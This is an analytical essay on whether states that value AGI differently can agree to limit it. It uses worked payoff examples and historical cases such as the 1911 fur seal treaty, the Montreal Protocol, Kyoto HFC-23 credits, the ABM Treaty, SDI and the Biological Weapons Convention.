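One reply to Mongin is that some deals produce a surplus whichever side's forecast is right. Disagreement might make such a deal easier to reach, but the gains would not depend on the disagreement.

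The table applies this idea to the contingent agreement and to a version in which B would lose only 40 by halting. In both, the limit is worth 60 to A if the capability appears. Each figure is A and B's combined expected gain, before inspection costs.

| Cost to B of halting | Each side uses its own forecast | Both use A's forecast (50%) | Both use B's forecast (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | −20 | −0.8 |
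| 40 | 29.2 | 10 | 0.4 |

The objection also applies to the original agreement. The agreement looks better than almost any ordinary trade when each side uses its own forecast, but it produces a loss when both use the same forecast, whichever one they choose. When B loses 40 by halting, the limit is worth more to A than to B, so they have a real gain to share.

Even then, one side can lose despite a total gain. Suppose A pays B 10 at signing. By A's forecast, B has given up 20 in return for 10. By B's forecast, A has paid 10 for something worth 1.2. Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every party must gain according to every party's beliefs. In their example, a father tells his daughter that if she is right about a bet, she is taking advantage of the other person's mistake. No payment at signing passes this test here, because A's forecast requires a payment between 20 and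 30 and B's requires one between 0.8 and 1.2.

A payment that depends on the same trigger avoids this problem. Suppose A promises to pay B 50 if the capability appears and B halts. Each gains 10 if it appears, and A pays nothing if it doesn't. Both expect to gain at any probability above zero, so neither is exploiting the other's forecast. The offer also reveals little about A's evidence, because A would make it however unlikely it thought the capability was. No such payment works in the original agreement, because A would pay at most 60 and B would want at least 100.

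However, the two states would have to pay some costs before the trigger, because they would need to agree on tests and run them for as long as the treaty lasted. If this cost each state 1, the treaty would produce an expected surplus only if the chance of the capability were above 10%. After testing costs, their expected joint gain would be 8 by A's forecast, but by B's they would lose 1.6. A could cover B's share of the testing, and B might then sign, but B would still think the two governments were spending a total of 2 to protect an expected gain of 0.4.

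Either side may also refuse to keep its promise once the trigger is reached. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI models have already met or nearly met conditions that people might have set in 2020 for a pause.

Paying at the trigger instead of at signing also removes most of A's advantage in dealing with a sceptic. If B would lose 40 by halting, it would accept anything above 0.8 at signing. If A instead promises 50 at the trigger, it expects to pay 25 by its own forecast, the same as it would expect to pay a rival that shared its forecast.

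## Can the convinced side pay for restraint instead?

A sceptical state that refuses a mutual limit may still stop its own programme for money. In the earlier example, a payment of just over 1.8 was enough to get B to accept a mutual limit. Governments have made similar bargains over seals, refrigerants and greenhouse gases, with results ranging from great success to an increase in the pollution that the payments were meant to reduce.

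### What sets the price

A side payment can make a deal work only if the deal leaves the two sides better off in total. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett points out that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives until cooperating serves those interests. He thinks most environmental treaties fail to do this.

If A pays B to halt alone, B wants at least 5.8 and A will pay at most 59, after their costs of 5 each. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what price two sides should agree on if they take turns making offers and delay harms both. The more patient side does better because it loses less by rejecting an offer and waiting. If offers follow quickly, each side's share of the surplus is proportional to the rate at which delay harms the other side.

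Suppose A expects AGI soon, so delay reduces a deal's value by 30% a year for A but only 10% for B. B then gets three quarters of the surplus of 53.2, and A pays 45.7, almost eight times the minimum B would accept. B's scepticism lowers that minimum, but it also lets B hold out for more, because A is in a greater hurry to reach a deal.

### A share of the seals

Most northern fur seals breed on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired when it bought Alaska in 1867. American companies killed young males on land, while ships hunted the seals in the open ocean. Baker, Wilke and Baltzo report in *The Northern Fur Seal* (1963) that hunters took almost a million skins at sea between 1879 and 1909. Between 60% and 80% of the seals they caught were female, and they failed to recover many of those they shot.

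In 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris ruled that the United States had no authority over foreign ships that hunted its seals on the high seas. Congress banned American citizens from hunting there in 1897, but Canadians kept hunting. The United States and Russia had the large herds, so they were in the position of A. Japan had few seals of its own, and Britain, which negotiated for Canada, had none.

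*The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, describes the bargaining from the American side. In 1898 negotiators reportedly came close to a deal that would have given Britain a large interest in the American seal herd and at least half a million dollars. The deal collapsed because the same commission could not settle the Alaskan boundary. Britain kept asking for compensation, but the United States refused to pay to end a business that it considered "no longer profitable" and bound to destroy itself.

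Japanese ships began hunting the American herd in 1901. The Paris rules did not bind them, which gave them an advantage over the Canadians. Soon 30 to 50 Japanese ships came each year. A deal with Britain was now worthless without one with Japan, and the Americans expected Japan to want whatever Britain got.

The four countries signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* in July 1911. All of them banned hunting at sea. The United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and 15% to Japan, and Japan promised 10% of its smaller catch to each of the other three. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it would recover from their shares of the skins. It could suspend the killing on land, but would then have to advance each of them $10,000 a year unless the herd fell below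 100,000. All four countries also banned imports of skins taken at sea, which left outsiders with few places to sell them.

The American herd recovered from about 216,000 animals in 1912, probably an undercount, to well over a million by 1963. Congress helped by stopping commercial killing for five years from 1912, according to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by NOAA, the American oceans agency. Japan ended the treaty in October 1941, but the four countries (now including the Soviet Union) kept the same shares when they signed a new one in 1957.

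Japan and Canada had a reason to keep their promise because their 15% would be worth more if the herd grew. AI restraint has no obvious equivalent. If B halts its programme, A avoids an expected harm of 64, but this produces nothing that A can share with B. A would have to offer B something else, such as money, trade concessions, access to its AI models, or advanced chips.

### Factories that stopped using CFCs

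The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because they wanted help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory's production line. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and developing countries had ended almost all their use of CFCs by 2010. Barrett counts the protocol among the few treaties that have succeeded.

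The fund's rule kept the price close to the sellers' minimum. Developing countries could claim the cost of a new production line, but not a share of what richer countries expected to gain from fewer skin cancers. They had reason to accept this because they would benefit from the ozone layer too. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing would have left them worse off than before.

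If A could hold B to a similar rule, A would pay 5.8 and keep almost the whole surplus. The fund can check a factory's costs against invoices, but in the example, 5 of B's 5.8 is its cost of agreeing, which only B's government knows. B could claim that cost was 30.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, a factory that destroyed the gas could earn credits, and governments or companies that bought the credits could emit more. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of credits went above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016).

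At first the rules limited how much waste gas a factory could claim credits for. Two Russian projects dropped those safeguards in 2011, and Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that waste gas at both rose abruptly to unprecedented levels in the same quarter. This was mostly because the plants produced more waste gas per tonne of refrigerant, not because they made more refrigerant. A third project, which never had any safeguards, showed a similar jump. The plants, which also earned credits for another gas, sulphur hexafluoride, received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits issued to them while no safeguards applied.

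The official auditor approved the change and also passed reports in which a plant destroyed more gas than it had produced. Lambert Schneider explained the temptation in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, saying the gases are so potent that a plant earns thousands of credits for each tonne it destroys.

The evidence from developing countries is more mixed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants there produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. But Carbon Pulse reports that a study by the think-tank Resources for the Future of 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 found that over-crediting and under-crediting nearly cancelled out. Some plants received too many credits, but others received too few because regulators calculated credits from old production levels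 while output kept rising.

The plants that received too few credits still took part because even those credits were very profitable. This suggests a use for unequal valuations unrelated to a low price. If A is willing to pay B far more than B gives up, A can set strict conditions, such as refusing to count most of the computing power B says it would have used, and B will probably still sign.

### Restraint that would have happened anyway

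Hardly any of the HFC-23 plants would have destroyed all their waste gas without payment, so the payments changed what they did, even if the plants were paid too much. Many other sellers of credits gave up nothing. Kollmuss and colleagues judge that about three quarters of the credits from Joint Implementation, the Kyoto scheme that included Russia and Ukraine, probably did not represent additional cuts. About 95% of the credits came from countries whose emission targets were far above what they would have emitted anyway. Because buyers used these credits to emit more, the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

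An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if it gave each state an allowance of training compute and let states trade. A sceptical state that never planned to use its allowance could sell it to a convinced state, and the world would train more frontier models than if trading were banned.

Even without trading, the cheapest restraint on offer may be the least useful. Suppose A faces one of two kinds of rival and thinks each equally likely.

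| Rival | What its programme is worth to it | Chance it goes ahead without a deal | Least it will accept | Harm A avoids if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely builder | 20 | 0.8 | 21 | 64 |
| Unlikely builder | 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 8 |

If A offers 10, only the kind of rival that is unlikely to build accepts. A pays 10, bears its own cost of 5, and avoids a harm of only 8, so it loses 7. If A offers 22, both kinds of rival accept. A avoids an average harm of 36 and spends 27 in total, so it gains 9. Offering a low price is therefore a bad way to buy restraint, because it attracts the rivals that were least likely to build.

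A would do better to judge B's plans by evidence such as data centres under construction, staff and signed contracts than by B's asking price or its word. The Americans had this kind of evidence about Japan, whose ships they could count. They were less sure about the Canadian business but paid Canada the same. Evidence about a frontier programme is harder to interpret, since a company can use the same data centre to train a new model or to run existing ones.

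Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the country hosting a project should not be the only one to check it. That country profits from every credit it approves. In an AI deal, B would similarly have a strong incentive to certify that it had been about to build.

### A reason to start a programme

If A pays states to halt frontier programmes, it also gives them a reason to start programmes that it then pays to halt. Suppose a programme would cost B 5 to start and would be worth only 2 to B, so B has never had one. If B learns that A pays 20 to halt such programmes, it can start one, accept the payment to halt it, bear 5 in inspection costs and end up 10 ahead.

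If A paid B according to the size of the training runs that B gave up, B could inflate its programme by announcing that it had planned an enormous one. This would be even easier than what the Russian plants did, because they had to produce the gas before they could claim for it.

The Multilateral Fund's executive committee dealt with a similar danger by setting a cutoff date. The fund does not pay to convert CFC production lines installed after July 1995, so nobody could build a factory in order to be paid to close it. A could likewise offer payment only for computing clusters and research teams that existed before it made the offer. A flat payment would also help, because B could not earn more by exaggerating once the terms were settled. Neither measure prevents B from expanding before an offer it expects, and governments rarely negotiate on a matter this large without warning.

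Other countries might also seek payment if they saw one state receive it. Once Japanese ships were hunting seals, any settlement had to include Japan, though no evidence suggests that they hunted in order to claim compensation. With AI, the harm that A fears may come from whichever state builds AGI, so A might have to pay several states. If A would spend at most 59 to remove the danger and three states each asked for 20, there would be no deal, even if none of the three cared much about AGI.

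### Strengthening a rival

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states will turn down a profitable deal if the other side profits more, since today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his formula, a state's satisfaction with a deal is

own gain − s × (partner's gain − own gain)

where s measures how much the state minds falling behind. (Grieco writes it as k, which here stands for the cost of agreeing.)

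With s at zero, the price of B's halt can lie anywhere between 5.8 and 59. If both states have an s of 1, so that a unit of difference matters as much as a unit of gain, A will pay no more than 41.3 and B will take no less than 23.5. However high s goes, the range still includes 32.4, because at that price both gain 26.6 and neither falls behind. Grieco's argument therefore does not rule out the sale as long as money can even out the gains. But the sale does become expensive, because B's minimum has quadrupled even though B still thinks its programme is almost worthless.

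However, equal gains in satisfaction may not be equal gains in power. B can spend A's money on missiles, whereas A's relief at B's halt has no military use. If each unit A pays lets B do A another unit of harm, A's maximum price falls from 59 to 29.5. But B would accept as little as 5.8, so a deal remains possible unless each unit paid does A more than about nine units of harm. A convinced government has little reason to fear this, since it believes B is giving up something far more dangerous than anything the money could buy. Voters or legislators in the same country who doubt AGI would see only a large payment to a rival.

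Grieco's critics have tried to identify when relative gains matter. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), used a formal model to argue that a gap in gains prevents cooperation when the side that gains more could benefit from using its advantage to attack. The gap matters much less if war would be too destructive to be worth fighting. This makes payments between nuclear powers more plausible, unless the payment helps to build a weapon that would let its owner fight a war with little damage to itself. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), found that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states and fades quickly as more take part. His result is less encouraging for AI, where two countries lead.

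Critics in A might also object to any reward for an adversary. Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint about American restraint in AI by arguing that the reason for restraint is that it benefits the United States, whatever it does for anyone else. A can defend a payment the same way, but only if B wouldn't have held back without it and can't use the money to do more harm than its programme would have done.

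Some kinds of help would barely strengthen B against A. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so A could safely share methods for keeping AI systems under control. But a government that does not expect superintelligence would hardly regard those methods as compensation for restraint.

### Limits on the payer

The payments under the fur seal treaty and the Multilateral Fund did not restrain the countries that made them. The United States and Russia accepted the same ban on hunting seals at sea as the other countries in the treaty, but both had already banned their own citizens from it. They kept the right to kill seals on land and shared the proceeds with the other countries. The industrialised countries that pay into the Multilateral Fund did limit themselves, ending most of their CFC production by 1996, well before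 developing countries had to. But they had accepted the principle of limits in 1987, before the fund existed, because they feared the damage to the ozone layer.

Likewise, money from A can stop B's AI programme, but A will stop its own only if it wants to or someone else pays it enough. On the earlier figures, A would want at least 25 to give up its programme and accept inspection, but B expects only 4 of harm from that programme. A might still stop unpaid if it feared losing control of superintelligence badly enough, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests, based on recent evidence, that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. A limit on A would then result from A's own fears, not from B's indifference to AGI.

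A one-sided purchase is also less secure than a mutual pause. In the pause that Gan describes, both countries continue safety research and neither falls behind an advancing rival. If A pays B to halt alone, B falls further behind every year. This may not trouble B at first, but A's new models could persuade B that it was wrong about AGI.

A state that sells its restraint can ask for new terms when circumstances change. In a 1926 note to Washington, *The Japanese Ambassador (Matsudaira) to the Secretary of State*, Japan put the number of seals at 840,000, up from 140,000 when the treaty was signed. It said the seals were now damaging its fisheries, and asked for some hunting at sea and new terms for the American payments. The treaty survived for another 15 years, and Japan could have resumed hunting with a few ships whenever it left. A state that had halted its frontier AI programme for years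 might need years more to rebuild it. If B changed its mind and wanted A to stop as well, it would have little to bargain with, because it would already have sold the one thing A wanted from it.

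## What happened when rivals valued a weapon differently?

The bargains over seals and refrigerants dealt with industries, but the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over weapons, and several times one of them valued a weapon far more than the other did. If such differences make limits easier to accept, the two governments should have agreed most easily when their valuations differed most. If the objection is right, however, the government that doubted the weapon should have cared little about restraining its rival.

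Three episodes test these predictions. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit missile defence when their views of its value were furthest apart, and succeeded once those views had moved closer. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders sought limits on an American programme that their own scientists doubted, then stopped insisting on them. The two countries agreed to ban biological weapons soon after the Americans had given theirs up as nearly useless, but the ban had no inspections and the Soviets ignored it.

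### Missile defence, 1967 to 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By early 1967 the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. An American briefing, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), judged the Soviet interceptor less advanced than a similar American design and warned that a fully effective system would need expensive improvements to air defences and civilian shelters.

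Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that attackers could overwhelm such defences with extra missiles, which cost less. He also thought ABM systems were dangerous. His view matched that of Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that potential enemies can cooperate over weapons because both want to avoid war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that theorists of this school wanted each side to remain able to destroy the other after being attacked. They favoured limits on ABM systems because a country that expects to escape retaliation has more reason to strike first.

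In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". British ministers had already raised the subject with him in London that February, according to notes in the archive. In his summary of the Glassboro talks, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Benjamin Read reports that Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara later recalled Kosygin replying that defence was moral and attack was not.

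Kosygin valued Soviet defences and saw little harm in American ones, so his b was high and his e was low. McNamara saw little value in American defences and more harm in Soviet ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that Soviet defences were worth 30 to Moscow and harmed the United States by 20, while American defences were worth 1 to Washington and harmed the Soviet Union by 2. The mutual limit the United States proposed would then have left the Americans 19 better off and the Soviets 28 worse off. Because the Soviet loss exceeds the American gain, no payment could have made the limit acceptable to both.

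The Soviets turned down President Lyndon Johnson's proposal for limits and agreed to talks only when he was about to leave office. His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually allow the United States to build a far better system than the Soviets could. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, an ABM system with a dozen major sites across the United States.

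Congress was much less keen. The Senate approved money for the first phase that August only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for all twelve sites, so they began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to the two sites that Congress had allowed the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two bases for each side, and the Soviets immediately accepted the principle of low limits. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two bases, which they later cut to one.

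The difference in valuation had therefore narrowed by the time of the deal. The Pentagon now wanted missile defence more than McNamara had, and Moscow would accept much less of it than Kosygin had defended. In the invented example, if the value of Soviet defences to Moscow fell to 15 and the harm it expected from American ones rose to 20, the Soviets would gain 5 from a mutual limit without any payment.

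The Soviets' reasons for changing position are less clear, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls the evidence limited and mixed. They may have come to accept McNamara's argument, or feared that the United States would build a better system than theirs. Not every Soviet shared Kosygin's view. An agenda that Soviet participants proposed for a meeting with Americans, now in the National Security Archive, includes ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin".

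The difference of opinion that helped to produce the treaty was within Washington. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency thought ABM systems would always be destabilising, and the treaty gave them immediate limits. Laird and Packard expected the technology to improve and Congress to change its mind. They got the right to keep researching and testing, and a clause that let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Both groups supported the treaty because they expected different futures, much like the parties to a contingent agreement. The United States used the withdrawal clause to leave in 2002.

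The Pentagon regretted its April 1970 offer almost immediately. That summer, Senate debates suggested that Congress might pay for more bases if they protected missile fields. The Pentagon then demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. American negotiators later lowered the demand to two for one, but the Soviets held out for equal numbers. The offer had looked like a small concession because Congress seemed unlikely to pay for the bases it gave up. In the report's terms, q was low, and when it seemed to rise, the Pentagon wanted better terms.

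### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1987

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against Soviet missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, was a research programme on lasers, interceptors and other weapons, many of them meant to be based in space.

Soviet scientists were sceptical of Star Wars. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) reconstructs their views from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. A government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already abandoned its own large missile-defence laser programme in 1978, because the lasers were not good enough to destroy warheads.

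Soviet leaders still wanted SDI limited. A shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. They also feared "space-strike weapons", meaning lasers in orbit that could hit targets on the ground, and this fear did not depend on SDI working as a shield. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was in fact developing a new offensive weapon. American physicists who studied the idea in 1986 thought such weapons were feasible but much less useful than nuclear missiles.

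Podvig adds a reason from inside the Soviet system. The defence ministries used SDI to argue for similar projects of their own, despite sceptical reports. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for space. Political leaders who worried about these programmes had no confidence they could control them. If the United States had accepted limits on SDI, the ministries would have lost their best argument. A government that doubts a technology may therefore want limits on its rival so that it can resist demands at home to copy the rival.

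At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered large cuts in offensive missiles if the United States would confine SDI testing to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, presents the summit as one of missed opportunities and misunderstandings.

Reykjavik shows that a state can want to limit a weapon even when it doubts the weapon will work. It also shows how much the other side's belief can matter, because Reagan gave up deep cuts in Soviet missiles to protect a system that nobody knew how to build. But the Soviet offer of missile cuts doesn't show how much Moscow valued limits on SDI. Podvig finds no sign that the Soviets ever considered trading missiles for those limits. They wanted to cut missiles anyway and thought that cuts would be unsafe without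 limits on defences.

At the end of February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He and Reagan signed that treaty in Washington in December. Gorbachev told Reagan there that he thought SDI was a waste of money and would not work, but that the Americans could deploy it if they wanted. The Soviets kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989, so their opposition faded gradually.

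Soviet doubts about SDI predated the speech by Andrei Sakharov that popular accounts credit for Gorbachev's change of policy. Soviet scientists had been making points similar to Sakharov's since 1983, and Gorbachev had asked his advisers in March 1986 whether they should be so afraid of SDI. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb but had not worked on nuclear weapons since 1968. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. At a Moscow forum in February 1987, with Gorbachev present, Sakharov criticised both SDI and the decision to hold up missile cuts because of it. Gorbachev changed his policy within weeks, and the speech may have made the change easier to defend.

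Podvig gives more weight to countermeasures. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the armed forces and the defence industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American missile defence. The ideas included rockets that finished firing sooner, rockets that spun to spread a laser's heat, decoys, and weapons to attack the satellites that SDI would need. Most of them used proven technology. By Soviet estimates, one package of anti-satellite projects would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000.

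Cheap countermeasures limited what American restraint could be worth to Moscow, much as export controls limited what A could demand in the earlier example. Soviet officials had compared possible responses in a memo of January 1987, a month before Gorbachev's decision, but the government did not approve the main programmes until that summer, so the countermeasures explain his confidence in December better than his concession in February.

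Gorbachev also had political reasons. He wanted a treaty to remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory at very short notice, and he was gaining control over the officials who opposed concessions. A New Books Network summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which leadership changes and other political uncertainty can make arms control possible.

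Some writers instead credit American pressure, arguing that SDI forced the Soviets to make concessions by threatening them with a race they could not afford. Podvig disagrees. Most of the projects in the Soviet response predated SDI, few of the rest got beyond research on paper, and he finds no evidence that they added much to the economic burden. Concern about wasteful military spending became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

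Whichever explanation is right, the Soviets' growing confidence that SDI was no threat led them to stop insisting on limits to it, as the objection predicts for a state that thinks its rival's programme is harmless. This removed an obstacle to a treaty on other weapons. A government that stops worrying about its rival's AI might likewise become easier to bargain with on trade or territory, but lose interest in limiting AI.

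### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. It asked for nothing in return. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who was then trying to exploit America's lead in missile defence, had requested the review that led to the decision.

Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own troops. American officials thought they could be used, since large trials in the Pacific had suggested that they could infect people over a wide area, but that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that germ weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.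 If the United States kept developing them, it might show others how.

For these reasons the American b was near zero and perhaps negative, so the United States had reason to stop without a deal. Its renunciation still helped start a treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

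The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued its biological weapons programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention looked like the easy agreement that unequal valuations are supposed to produce, because the United States gave up nothing it wanted to keep. But its doubts about the weapon also gave it little reason to insist on proof that the Soviets had stopped. It thought nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack, so it expected little benefit from Soviet compliance. It also could not threaten to resume a programme it had already decided was not worth having. A state that doubted AGI's value and felt safe from its rival's cheating could make the same mistake.

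Low American interest may not be the only reason for the lack of inspections. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and resemble a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors would have needed access to many sites. Even a government that badly feared Soviet biological weapons might have failed to get a treaty with inspections capable of finding them.

### Inspections and the rarity of arms control

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. An arms race costs both sides money, so both could usually gain from a deal that left them in the same position without the expense. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail to make one, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspection.

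Inspectors also learn things beyond whether a state is complying. According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

Their formula for the first requirement shows how a state's opinion of a weapon affects the monitoring it needs. Suppose B could try to build a weapon in secret, at a cost of 2 and with a 10% chance of success in each period. Success would be worth 100 more to B than the breakdown of the deal would. The deal gives the two sides a joint surplus of 20, which A can use to reward B as long as B behaves. With no discount for delay, B stays honest if

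(0.1 + 0.9 × chance of detection) × 20 ≥ 0.1 × 100 − 2

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is 8. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, either because A catches it or because B succeeds and A then finds out. A must have at least a one in three chance of catching B in any period.

If B thought success was worth only 30, its temptation would fall to 1, and it would comply even if A had no chance of catching it early. At 20, the temptation would be zero and B would have no reason to build the weapon even without a deal, so Coe and Vaynman leave out such cases. A state that doubts the weapon's value therefore needs less inspection than one that is convinced of it, but A has to know that B's doubts are real. Anyone who took the Soviet Union's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that Moscow thought germ weapons were useless would have been wrong.

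Coe and Vaynman's history supports the idea that inspection matters more than how much each side wants a weapon. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They did not limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and inspectors would have learned too much. Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its forces were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors partly because the inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, where they might have learned how to overthrow him.

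The theory also provides another explanation for the ABM Treaty. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the later treaty talks to better satellites, which let each side count the other's weapons without entering its territory. Large radars and missile bases are easy to see from above. But American satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union in 1967, when Kosygin defended ABM systems on their merits. Satellites probably made a deal possible, but the two sides wanted one because their views had moved closer together.

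The two sides solved the inspection problem in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor at the gate of one missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a legal one.

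### When one side expects to win the race

Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models a race between states with conflicting interests, where it is uncertain whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. The model supports a common criticism of arms control, that it is hard to achieve when it is most needed.

If both sides knew which of them would give up first, the weaker one would have little reason to start racing. While they disagree about this, the side that expects to win will want terms that reflect that expectation. Laird and Packard demanded such terms when they asked for four American bases to one Soviet base, and the Soviets refused. In the contest model, a convinced state facing a sceptic had the same reason to reject equal limits.

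The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, takes a harsher view, rejecting the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Kosygin's refusal in 1967 fits this view, and Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons fits the related idea that states most readily give up weapons they don't need. The ABM Treaty fits less well. Soviet leaders accepted tight limits on a weapon their premier had defended less than three years earlier, so a government's view of what is critical can change quickly.

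Different valuations can also help rivals when they trade across issues. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States have ten tons of battleships for every six that Japan had. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a large advantage close to home. Each side got more of what it most wanted, as in Lax and Sebenius's example of Egypt and Israel. This worked because Japan wanted something that the Americans could give up, whereas Kosygin saw little to gain from an American promise not to build defences.

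### How much three cases can prove

| Period | American view | Soviet view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1967 | Wasteful and dangerous | Useful and harmless | No limit |
| ABM, 1970–72 | Promising, but Congress would not pay for much | Acceptable at low levels | Equal, low limits |
| SDI, 1986 | Worth protecting | Doubtful, but a threat | No limit |
| SDI, 1987 | Worth protecting | Doubtful and cheap to counter | No limit, but a treaty on other missiles |
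| Biological weapons, 1972 | Of little use | Worth keeping in secret | A ban that one side broke |

Three cases cannot show how often unequal valuations help or hurt, especially since they were chosen because the rivals disagreed about a weapon's value. All three involve the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A state without nuclear weapons might have feared SDI or Soviet biological weapons far more. The Soviet side of the ABM and biological cases is also much less documented than the American side, and Podvig could write his account of SDI only because Kataev's papers survived.

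These few cases are enough to show that a large difference in valuation does not always produce a limit, since it did not in 1967 or 1986. They also show that a state can want to limit a weapon it has doubts about. Moscow pressed for limits on SDI while its own experts questioned whether SDI would work. The cases are weaker evidence that narrowing valuations causes deals. A deal followed narrowing valuations only once, over ABM systems, and better satellites and an unwilling Congress may have been largely responsible for it.

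### Where AI differs from these weapons

Governments owned all three programmes. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an announcement because the state ran it. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop development would have to pass laws or use existing powers against its own firms. Those firms would fight back harder than the Soviet ministries did, because they have customers as well as officials on their side. The Soviet experience suggests that such a government might want a treaty, because it would be easier to restrain domestic companies if foreign ones had to stop too.

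Private ownership may make inspection easier in some places. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors pose less of a threat when they visit civilian firms that have no part in a country's defence, and when a free press already reports much of what they would learn. A data centre that runs shopping websites would meet the first condition, unless it also trained models for an intelligence agency.

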